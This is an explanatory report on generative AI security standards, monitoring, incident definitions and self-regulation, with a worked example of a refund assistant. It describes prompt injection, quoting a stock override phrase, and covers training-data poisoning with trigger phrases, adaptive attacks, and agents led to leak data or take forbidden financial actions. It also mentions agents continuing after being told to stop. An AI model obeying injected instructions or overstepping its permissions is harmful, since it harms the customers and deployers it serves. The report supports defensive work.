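# Generative AI security and misuse: standards, self-regulation, monitoring and incident reporting

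## Generative AI tools, their failures and the bodies that set rules for them

A generative AI tool is a product that uses a trained model to produce text, code, images or actions. Examples include ChatGPT and coding agents, which edit and run software over many steps with little human direction. Most such tools use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can support many applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls the most capable foundation models "frontier models".

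Governments and customers ask the companies behind generative AI tools to secure them against attackers, to watch for people who use them to do harm, and to tell an authority when something goes wrong. Testing before release cannot replace this work, because real use brings attacks and purposes that the testers did not foresee, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that a flaw in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

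### The supply chain, and who can see what

Four parties matter most. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains the model. A cloud host runs the model on its own computers and rents out access. A deployer builds the model into a service, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A user types into that service. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists six roles, including separate ones for data providers and for intermediaries between model and product. One company may hold several roles, as OpenAI does by being both developer and deployer of ChatGPT.

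The developer knows the most about how the model was made, including what data it was trained on, what safety problems turned up and how it did on internal tests, but keeps much of this private. What the developer knows about the model's use depends on how customers reach it. When a deployer connects directly through OpenAI's programming interface (API), OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Under the strictest setting, zero data retention, OpenAI's staff cannot review any content except images that an automated check flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that some harmful intentions become clear only when someone looks at several interactions together.

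A developer with full logs may still see only the deployer's account. A bank's chatbot, for example, sends thousands of customers' questions through one account without giving the developer their names. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommend that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled version of the user's name or email address that stays the same across requests. This lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* include blocking a single user among the possible responses to abuse. The identifier is optional, but if a deployer omits it, one customer's misuse is more likely to disrupt the service for everyone else.

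The cloud host Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer gets neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. For three recent models from the developer Anthropic (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic receives none of this material, although it is Anthropic that makes the review a condition of access. A customer who has not agreed to the review gets an error message instead of an answer.

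These arrangements change quickly and differ by model. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting, required for some models, that let AWS share customers' data with the model's developer. AWS now says it shares none. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged. If a person splits one harmful project between OpenAI's own interface and Bedrock, neither company has a full record of it.

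The deployer, by contrast, knows its customers and its own business but not much about the model. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people working in critical infrastructure said they had limited sight of upstream changes and of what later happened to their data, and some doubted that their contracts really restrained the supplier. Deployers can also miss disclosures within their own business. One interviewee described an AI-generated analysis that revealed a colleague's pay, although nobody had broken an access rule. The tool had worked it out from material the employee was allowed to open, and an access log does not catch that sort of disclosure.

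Users see only a tool's output, but they or the people they harm are often the first to know that something has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Some victims never used the tool, such as a person whose face appears in a fabricated image.

All this assumes that the model stays on somebody's servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately. The developer of such an "open-weight" model can do little to monitor its use and cannot recall it. Hosting sites can remove their copies, but others remain. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that detection requires several actors to share their information.

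### Four kinds of trouble

People use "AI incident" loosely for events that call for different responses. In an attack on the system, an outsider turns the tool against its owner or users, as when someone manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of another person's account. In misuse, the tool may work as designed and the harm comes from the person using it, as when a fraudster generates a fake video for a scam. An unintended action comes from the model itself, as when an agent carries on with a task after its user has told it to stop. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. For example, researchers found that slight changes to a stop sign could fool image-recognition software, but McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, declined to count the finding as an incident because nobody had yet exploited it.

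Attacks, misuse, unintended actions and vulnerabilities call for different remedies from different people. A security team blocks an attack. Misuse requires a decision about a person, such as whether to ban them or call the police. After an unintended action, the developer may need to revise the model or its permissions. A vulnerability is best fixed before its details circulate. An event can fit more than one of these categories, and *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats misuse, failure and security as overlapping lenses. For example, if an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do so, the agent's owner sees an unintended action, and only someone who can inspect the page and the agent's records will recognise an attack.

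That example is a prompt injection, one of three attacks that recur in security documents on generative AI. A language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to work on as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from content. An attacker exploits this by writing instructions into the content. In the crude version, the user types "ignore the previous instructions and do this instead", an example OpenAI gives. In the subtler version, someone other than the user hides the instructions in an email, a web page or a CV, perhaps as white text on a white background. OpenAI advises deployers to limit how much text a user can enter, which helps against the crude version but does little against hidden text in a page that the tool fetches. The damage depends on what the tool can do. A chatbot may give a silly answer, while an agent with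 access to a mailbox can send emails.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker plants material in the data the model will learn from, for instance by publishing web pages that pair an unusual phrase with a particular response. The finished model may behave normally until someone uses the phrase. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore extends data protection across collection, processing and training. Deployers can do little about poisoning directly because developers usually disclose little about their training data.

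The third is theft of model weights. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, including any capabilities the developer had restricted with filters and account checks, and can remove the safeguards added in training. The result resembles an unintended open-weight release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case. They also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of good defences, especially since a competent thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

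### What counts as an incident

Two general definitions have wide currency, and they part ways over events in which nobody came to harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its definition of an AI incident in May 2024. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm but has not is an AI hazard.

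The AI Incident Database is a public archive that volunteers and editors compile largely from press reports and official documents. It defines an incident differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. The database classifies anything short of this, such as an unexploited vulnerability, as an "issue".

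Atherton and McGregor give an example that the two definitions classify differently. A fraudster clones a voice, and the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. The database counts this as an incident if sources document the chain of events and the intervention. On its plainest reading, the OECD definition makes it only a hazard, because no money was lost and no property was harmed. One could argue that the victim's fright was itself harm to health, since the definition sets no minimum. If the employee had not stepped in and the money had been lost, both would count it as an incident. If the voice-cloning service had blocked the request, the database would usually record no near harm, because a built-in safeguard had worked. The database will therefore show little of the misuse that a company stops with its own filters, even if the company stops a great deal.

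How a collection gathers events also affects its totals. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If articles in a cluster are classified differently, the majority classification applies, so two articles about what might have happened can outweigh one that reports what did. The totals from the monitor and the database therefore count different things, and adding them together or using one to check the other would be a mistake.

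Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses because they reveal dangerous conditions before anyone is injured. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Legislators have mostly defined the events that companies must report more narrowly, generally focusing on actual harm.

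### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Standards set out much of what companies should do about these problems. A standard is a published set of requirements, and following it is voluntary unless something else makes it mandatory. Four names come up repeatedly.

- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a membership body, with many companies among its members, that writes standards for digital technology and that EU law recognises as a European standards organisation.
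- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that publishes technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies.
- ISO/IEC stands for two international bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write AI standards through a joint committee of national delegations.
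- CEN-CENELEC is the European counterpart, a pair of bodies made up of national standards organisations, and it is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

A law can give a standard force without making it compulsory. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way. California's SB 53 gives standards less force, requiring large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

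Contracts reach further down the supply chain than most laws. A hospital buying a chatbot can require the seller to meet a named standard, and the seller will pass the requirement on to its own suppliers. Anthropic's review condition on Bedrock is not a standard, but it shows how firmly contract terms can bind, since it applies to both the host and every customer who wants the model. Governments can set similar conditions as larger buyers. US federal agencies buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls, and companies that want the business have to meet its requirements. Insurers apply pressure less directly. They ask applicants which security measures they have in place, set the price accordingly, and may contest a claim if the answers were false.

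A court deciding a negligence case after harm has occurred can also use a published standard as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done. Following common industry practice is not a sure defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case about barges lost in a storm, the court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the trade did not supply them. It is unsettled how far this reasoning applies to generative AI. Bengio and colleagues note that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, so a claimant may struggle to show who failed to take reasonable care.

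## What cybersecurity standards ask of a generative AI system

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions cover an AI system's life cycle, from the decision to build it to the deletion of its data. National standards bodies adopt European Standards (ENs) as their own, and they had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse this one and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

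The European Standard began as a voluntary code of practice from the British government, and one of its definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI developed the code into a technical specification, which it announced in April 2025 with the same number of principles and provisions (ETSI, 2025). The standard covers generative AI and other systems that use deep neural networks, but it is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them.

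### ETSI's baseline, phase by phase

Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall". A company that claims to follow the standard must meet the requirements that apply to it but may ignore the recommendations. It has to make that claim only if a contract or law demands it, and the standard does not yet seem to be linked to any law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. If that is correct, following the standard does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

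The standard divides duties among developers, system operators and data custodians. A system operator is roughly what other documents call a deployer. A data custodian controls permissions for the data and is responsible for its integrity; this might be the department that owns a firm's customer records. Developers include anyone who creates or adapts a model "and/or system", so a retailer that builds a chatbot around a rented model is both a developer and a system operator, and cannot leave the developer's duties to the model's supplier.

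| Phase | Principles | Who is mainly responsible | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | Developers and system operators; data custodians as well under principle 1 | 18 of 26 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Developers and system operators; data custodians as well under 5 and 7; developers alone under 8 | 22 of 31 |
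| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | System operators, with information from developers | 4 of 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers and system operators | 3 of 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers and system operators, who have to involve data custodians | 2 of 2 |

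At the design stage, the operator or developer has to write down the business problem, the security risks and the planned mitigations as part of deciding whether to build the system. Both have to model threats, which means working out how someone might attack the system, and repeat this when a setting changes. Developers also have to manage the risk of unneeded functions, such as image input in a model that a service uses only for text. If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the operator, and the operator has to tell end-users.

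For a tool that can take actions, the most useful design provision is 5.1.2-6, which limits the AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires. Provision 5.1.2-2 is more ambitious. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but it doesn't list the attacks or set a pass mark. The provisions on human oversight are mostly advisory. Companies should make it possible for a person to oversee the system, but they have to build and verify technical measures to support that oversight only if they count it as a risk control.

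The development phase contains the largest share of the mandatory work, and much of it is ordinary software security. Companies must keep an inventory of their assets and how these connect, control access to models and data, separate development from live systems, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and test their incident and recovery plans. Other duties are specific to AI. Developers must record where public training data came from, because poisoned data may be discovered only after training, if at all. They must also publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) for the model components they share, so that recipients can check that nobody has swapped them. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must write down its reasons and share them with end-users.

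Testing is mandatory, but companies largely decide how well to do it. Developers must assess the security of every model and application they release, and operators must test before deployment. Using independent testers and sharing the findings with operators are only recommended. A developer can meet the requirement by testing with its own staff and not sharing the results, which leaves the operator with the limited knowledge of the model described earlier.

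At deployment, operators have to tell end-users how the service uses and stores their data and what the tool cannot do reliably. Support for people affected by a security incident is only recommended. Maintenance has the smallest share of mandatory requirements of any phase. Developers have to supply security updates where possible, and operators have to log what the system and its users do. Checking those logs for anomalies is only recommended, so a company could conform without ever reviewing them. Treating a major update as a new model, with new tests, is also a recommendation. When a system reaches the end of its life, developers and operators have to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details and involve the data custodian. The same applies when they transfer a model to another owner.

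### The companion report on generative AI

ETSI announced the standard in January 2026, before its companion for generative AI was published. ETSI (2026) said the companion would apply the 13 principles to generative AI and be "more prescriptive" where necessary. The companion, TR 104 159, came out later that month. It is a technical report (TR), which informs readers but sets no requirements, and on security it is less prescriptive than the standard.

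ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) is mainly a survey of harms and countermeasures. It covers deepfakes, misinformation, spam, malicious code, leaks of confidential data and copyright, and it summarises laws from jurisdictions including Brazil and Utah. To counter poisoned training images, for example, it suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and comparing them to find outliers. Its closing table sorts controls under seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability, but does not include a version of provision 5.1.2-6 for generative AI.

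The report does fill one gap by explaining prompt injection. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a document or an email, among the risks specific to AI, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling recommends that threat models address AI-specific attacks, and gives data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data as examples. A careful company would include prompt injection anyway, but the provision only says "should" here, so an assessor could not fault a company under it for leaving prompt injection out.

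### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the American counterpart, works differently. It is a voluntary catalogue of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and it does not prescribe how to achieve them. The current version, 2.0, groups the outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A "community profile" sets priorities among the outcomes for one sector or subject, and NIST has produced profiles for manufacturing and finance, among others. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of a profile for AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596).

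The draft considers each of the framework's outcomes under three focus areas. "Secure" covers the AI systems an organisation brings into its operations. "Defend" covers the use of AI to improve the organisation's cyber defence. "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI, and applies even to organisations that don't use AI. For each outcome, the draft shows the three areas side by side, with priorities and considerations, and NIST asked reviewers whether this layout helps.

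The difference between the areas is easiest to see in a single outcome, PR.AA-05, which the framework lists under "protect". It calls for an organisation to define, enforce and review access permissions and to grant no more access than a task needs. For Secure, that means treating a chatbot as an account with its own permissions and deciding which files it can open and which functions it can call. For Defend, a security team that lets an AI tool cut infected computers off the network has to decide which machines the tool may isolate without asking a person. For Thwart, the weak point may have nothing to do with the organisation's AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to break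 into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step, a method that ordinary access control would have countered.

A second outcome, DE.CM-09, falls under "detect" and calls for monitoring hardware, software and their data for signs of trouble. Under Secure, the company monitors which documents its chatbot retrieves and which actions it takes, because a conversation may look harmless even when the action does not. Under Defend, the company can use generative AI to search large amounts of network information quickly, a use that GAO also describes, but analysts still have to check the alerts. Monitoring is harder under Thwart. In June 2026, according to GAO, investigators revealed that attackers had set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and report which techniques worked. A clean result from one of those products is therefore weaker evidence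 that a file is safe, and monitoring has to detect what a program does after it gets in.

The profile is unfinished, and its priorities may still change. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST had planned to release the next formal stage, an "initial public draft", during 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, the first on changes that NIST (2026) proposed in response to the comments. A roadmap that NIST (2026) presented in May listed the initial public draft and a third workshop as still to come, and a second public draft with a question mark. In November 2026 the project page listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and the latest draft there was still the one from December 2025.

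The page is also now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. The page still counts any model that generates text or images as "Generative SI", so the new term does not limit the subject to exceptionally powerful systems.

US organisations have to look to a parallel project for concrete controls. An "overlay" selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST (2026) lists four overlays for AI, including IR 8605B for generative systems and IR 8605D for agents. Megas and colleagues present the overlays as the implementation side of the work. Assessors can check controls more easily than outcomes, so the overlays may matter more than the profile in contracts.

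### ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and OWASP

ISO/IEC 27001, which ETSI's standard cites in its principle on threats, sets requirements for managing information security. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI. Both are management-system standards, which require an organisation to set a policy, assess its risks, choose how to treat them, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements, which is a large part of the standards' appeal to buyers. The certificate covers the organisation's management processes, so a certified company's chatbot could still follow an instruction hidden in a document it opens. ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks on AI systems, but it is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

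CEN-CENELEC has been drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to turn Article 15 of the EU's AI Act into technical requirements. The article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Once the Commission lists the standard, systems that meet it will be presumed to comply with the article's cybersecurity requirements, a presumption that EN 304 223 appears not to provide. Most customer-service chatbots fall outside the article because they are not high-risk.

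The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models. Nobody can be certified against the list, but it is closer to the attacker's view than any of the formal standards. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection first and "excessive agency" sixth. OWASP divides excessive agency into too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. ETSI cites a sister project, the OWASP AI Exchange, under 10 of its 13 principles.

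| Document | Who is bound | How testable it is | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Whoever adopts it or accepts it in a contract | An assessor can check most provisions from documents and settings; no required level of resistance | No provision names them; the limit on permissions applies |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Nobody; voluntary and still in draft | Outcomes need local measures before anyone can test them | A separate overlay deals with them |
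| ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001 | Whoever seeks certification or accepts it in a contract | Outside certifiers check the management system | Only through the company's own risk assessment |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Nobody directly; supports a duty on providers of high-risk systems | Depends on the final text | Only if the system is high-risk |
| OWASP list | Nobody | Testers can try each risk against a live system | Excessive agency covers them in part; OWASP has a separate list for agents |

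Current standards cover agents least well, and the standards bodies are filling the gap piecemeal. ETSI's companion report has a single note that the principles of trustworthy AI also apply to agents. In November 2026, NIST (2026) opened a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and their mitigations for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy will give people the common terms they need to write requirements, but it doesn't set any requirements itself.

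NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) offers ten voluntary practices, tied to the Cybersecurity Framework, for preparing for and handling incidents with agents. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency.) It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say that deployers may use it too. Its central concept is the "control incident", which by definition requires that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent's action. An agent that sends out a file because it followed instructions on a web page would seem to fall outside that definition, even if serious harm results.

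### A refund assistant under each standard

Suppose a retailer rents a model from a developer and uses it to run an assistant on its website. The assistant reads the returns policy, internal product notes and customers' order records, and it can issue refunds through the payment system. This use fits NIST's profile, since Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists customer service among the draft's examples for Secure.

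Under ETSI's fifth principle, the retailer starts with an inventory of the assets it owns or controls: the system prompt (the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave), the document collection, the order records, the logs, the access key for the developer's service and the credential that lets the assistant call the refund function. This credential deserves the most protection because it allows the assistant's output to trigger a refund. The inventory also has to show how the assets connect. For example, an assessor would want to see that a file uploaded by a customer reaches the same model that has access to the refund credential.

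The first threat is a hidden instruction, such as text in a photograph or letter that a customer uploads as proof of damage, telling the assistant to approve a full refund. ETSI's standard calls for checks on inputs and for permissions no wider than the function requires. The Cybersecurity Framework's PR.AA-05 sets the same limit on permissions, and the case would fall under both prompt injection and excessive agency in OWASP's list. The sound way to meet all three is to put the decisive checks outside the model. Ordinary code in the payment system confirms that the order exists, belongs to the customer who is logged in, has not already been refunded and cost at least as much as the amount requested. Requests above a set amount, say £50, go to an employee.

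An assessor should give little weight to a policy document in which the retailer promises all this. The permission settings are better evidence, along with a test in which someone sends improper requests straight to the refund function, as if an attacker had taken over the model completely. If the function refuses them, that result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Where the retailer relies on an employee's approval, ETSI's provision on oversight as a risk control applies, and the assessor can ask for a sample of past decisions. If every approval took two seconds and no request was refused, that would suggest that employees approve requests without reviewing them.

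The second threat is disclosure. The assistant may reveal one customer's address to another, or quote an internal note about when staff may make exceptions to the rules. ETSI requires that sensitive data be protected against unauthorised access and that data custodians judge whether the intended use suits the data's sensitivity. PR.AA-05 applies again, this time to read access, and OWASP lists sensitive information disclosure second. The control is to search for documents with the customer's permissions instead of the assistant's, so that the model never receives another person's record. To test it, the assessor opens two customer accounts and tries to obtain the details of each from the other. A system prompt instruction not to disclose sensitive data would not be acceptable evidence, because the model may not follow it.

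The third threat is a tampered document. Someone with access to the collection, such as a contractor, could change the returns period from 30 days to 300, and the assistant would then approve late refunds. The payment checks above would miss these refunds because each order is real and each amount is correct. ETSI requires version control and authentication for assets and recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. OWASP treats such tampering as a form of data poisoning, and DE.CM-09 calls for monitoring that could reveal a sudden rise in late refunds. The assessor would look for a log showing who made every edit, an alert that fired during a trial edit, and a record of when staff last restored the collection from a backup.

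Under ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001, the certifier would look for the same kind of evidence for all three threats: an entry in the retailer's risk assessment, a chosen treatment, a person responsible and a record that an internal auditor checked the work. If the refund function fails its test, that evidence is useful because it shows who had to fix the function. CEN-CENELEC's standard would not normally apply, because refund decisions are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, though the retailer could use parts of it.

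This evidence can go out of date, because the developer may replace the model next month, perhaps without the retailer noticing. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, but only recommends repeating the security tests after a major update. The assessor therefore has to check which version of the model each test report covers. Results for the model's own behaviour may not hold after a change of model, although those for the refund function still will.

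### Whether the requirements stop attacks

Critics object that these standards check what a company does and cannot show that its model resists attack. The text of EN 304 223 supports this objection. It requires developers to make systems that withstand attacks and to test them, but it sets no result that a test must reach. A company could train its staff, model its threats and document its assessment in full even if its model failed every test.

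*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which used attackers who did not adapt to the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. An assessor who accepts a developer's low failure rate without asking whether the attackers adapted could likewise overestimate a system's security.

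*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which many attackers made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 complete AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, some by getting an agent to release data or carry out a forbidden financial action. That was only about 3 per cent of the total, but nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

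A system that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail when an attacker can retry freely. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises this chance, while locking accounts after a few suspicious requests lowers it. The number of tries the refund assistant allows a customer is therefore a security setting.

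Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have made improvements since. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that attacks succeeded less often against newer models, but still often worked when the attacker had several tries. The exact rates will have changed again with this year's models. Models still cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material they process, which is the underlying weakness these attacks exploit.

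The standards bodies largely accept that controls cannot remove all the risk. Provision 5.1.3-4 of ETSI's standard states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a company applies, and developers have to pass on information about threats they cannot fix. The companion report acknowledges that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, does not fully reproduce real use and yields results that are hard to compare between models. OWASP also doubts that a foolproof defence against prompt injection exists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidelines ETSI cites, said in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely and advised designers to limit what a deceived model can do. When the standard came out, the chair of ETSI's AI security committee expressed more confidence than its text supports, speaking of "full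 confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design".

The reply works well for the refund assistant but less well for other tools. The refund assistant's worst action is a payment, which ordinary software can check against an order. Software can't so easily check a coding agent or an assistant with access to a mailbox, because whether an email should be sent depends on what it says and who receives it. Limiting these tools' permissions still reduces the damage, but it also removes much of what the customer is paying for, so the model's own resistance matters more.

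A buyer who needs assurance on that point can add a contract clause that sets a maximum success rate for attackers after a stated number of tries, requires testers who know the defences and adapt their attacks to them, and requires a new test whenever the model changes. ETSI's standard already recommends independent testers, and a separate specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformity with it, but the buyer has to set the required result.

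## What companies promise on their own, and who checks

A contract can protect a buyer with the power to demand one, but most people a model could harm have no contract with its developer. They depend on the law and on developers' voluntary promises. Such promises are a form of self-regulation, in which companies set their own rules, alone or through an industry body.

### Frameworks, policies, industry bodies and the EU's Code

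Developers make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, the results that would lead it to add safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has filters that block such help. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

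These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the largest developers now have to publish one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. They also have to comply with what they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. But each developer still decides what its framework contains, and can lawfully lower a safeguard if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

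In a usage policy, users promise the company not to do things like write malware or harass people with the tool. The company may close the account of anyone who does. A victim of misuse usually can't enforce the policy, because it is an agreement between the company and the user.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It supports safety research and helps its members exchange information. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose supply-chain guidance came up earlier, has a wider membership, including chipmakers and security firms, and writes guidance and tools. Neither body inspects its members, and joining does not commit a company to any particular level of safety.

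The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act imposes broad duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and stricter ones on providers of the most capable models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted the Code in a process organised by the European Commission's AI Office. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them in some other way.

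The safety chapter is more demanding than companies' own frameworks usually were. A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each of its most capable models before release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search has found nobody qualified. Serious incidents must be reported by set deadlines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

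| Instrument | The promise | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer will test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards to match | The developer; SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons | Criticism, and civil penalties where a law requires compliance |
| Usage policy | Users will not use the tool for listed purposes | The developer | The developer may restrict or close the account |
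| Frontier Model Forum | Members will share information and support research | Its members | No public penalty |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Members will develop guidance together; following it is optional | Its members | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories will meet the AI Act's duties in the ways the Code describes | The AI Office organises revisions with providers and experts | The signatory may have to prove compliance another way; fines apply if it has breached the Act |

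### Sharing vulnerabilities and threat information

Companies also promise to act on flaws that outsiders report. The usual procedure in software is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher privately tells the product's owner about a flaw, gives the owner a fixed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Without the deadline, the owner could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

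Generative AI makes this procedure harder to follow. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, and retraining a model may weaken the attack without removing it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordinating centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. Without such a centre, a researcher has to work out which companies to tell and contact each one.

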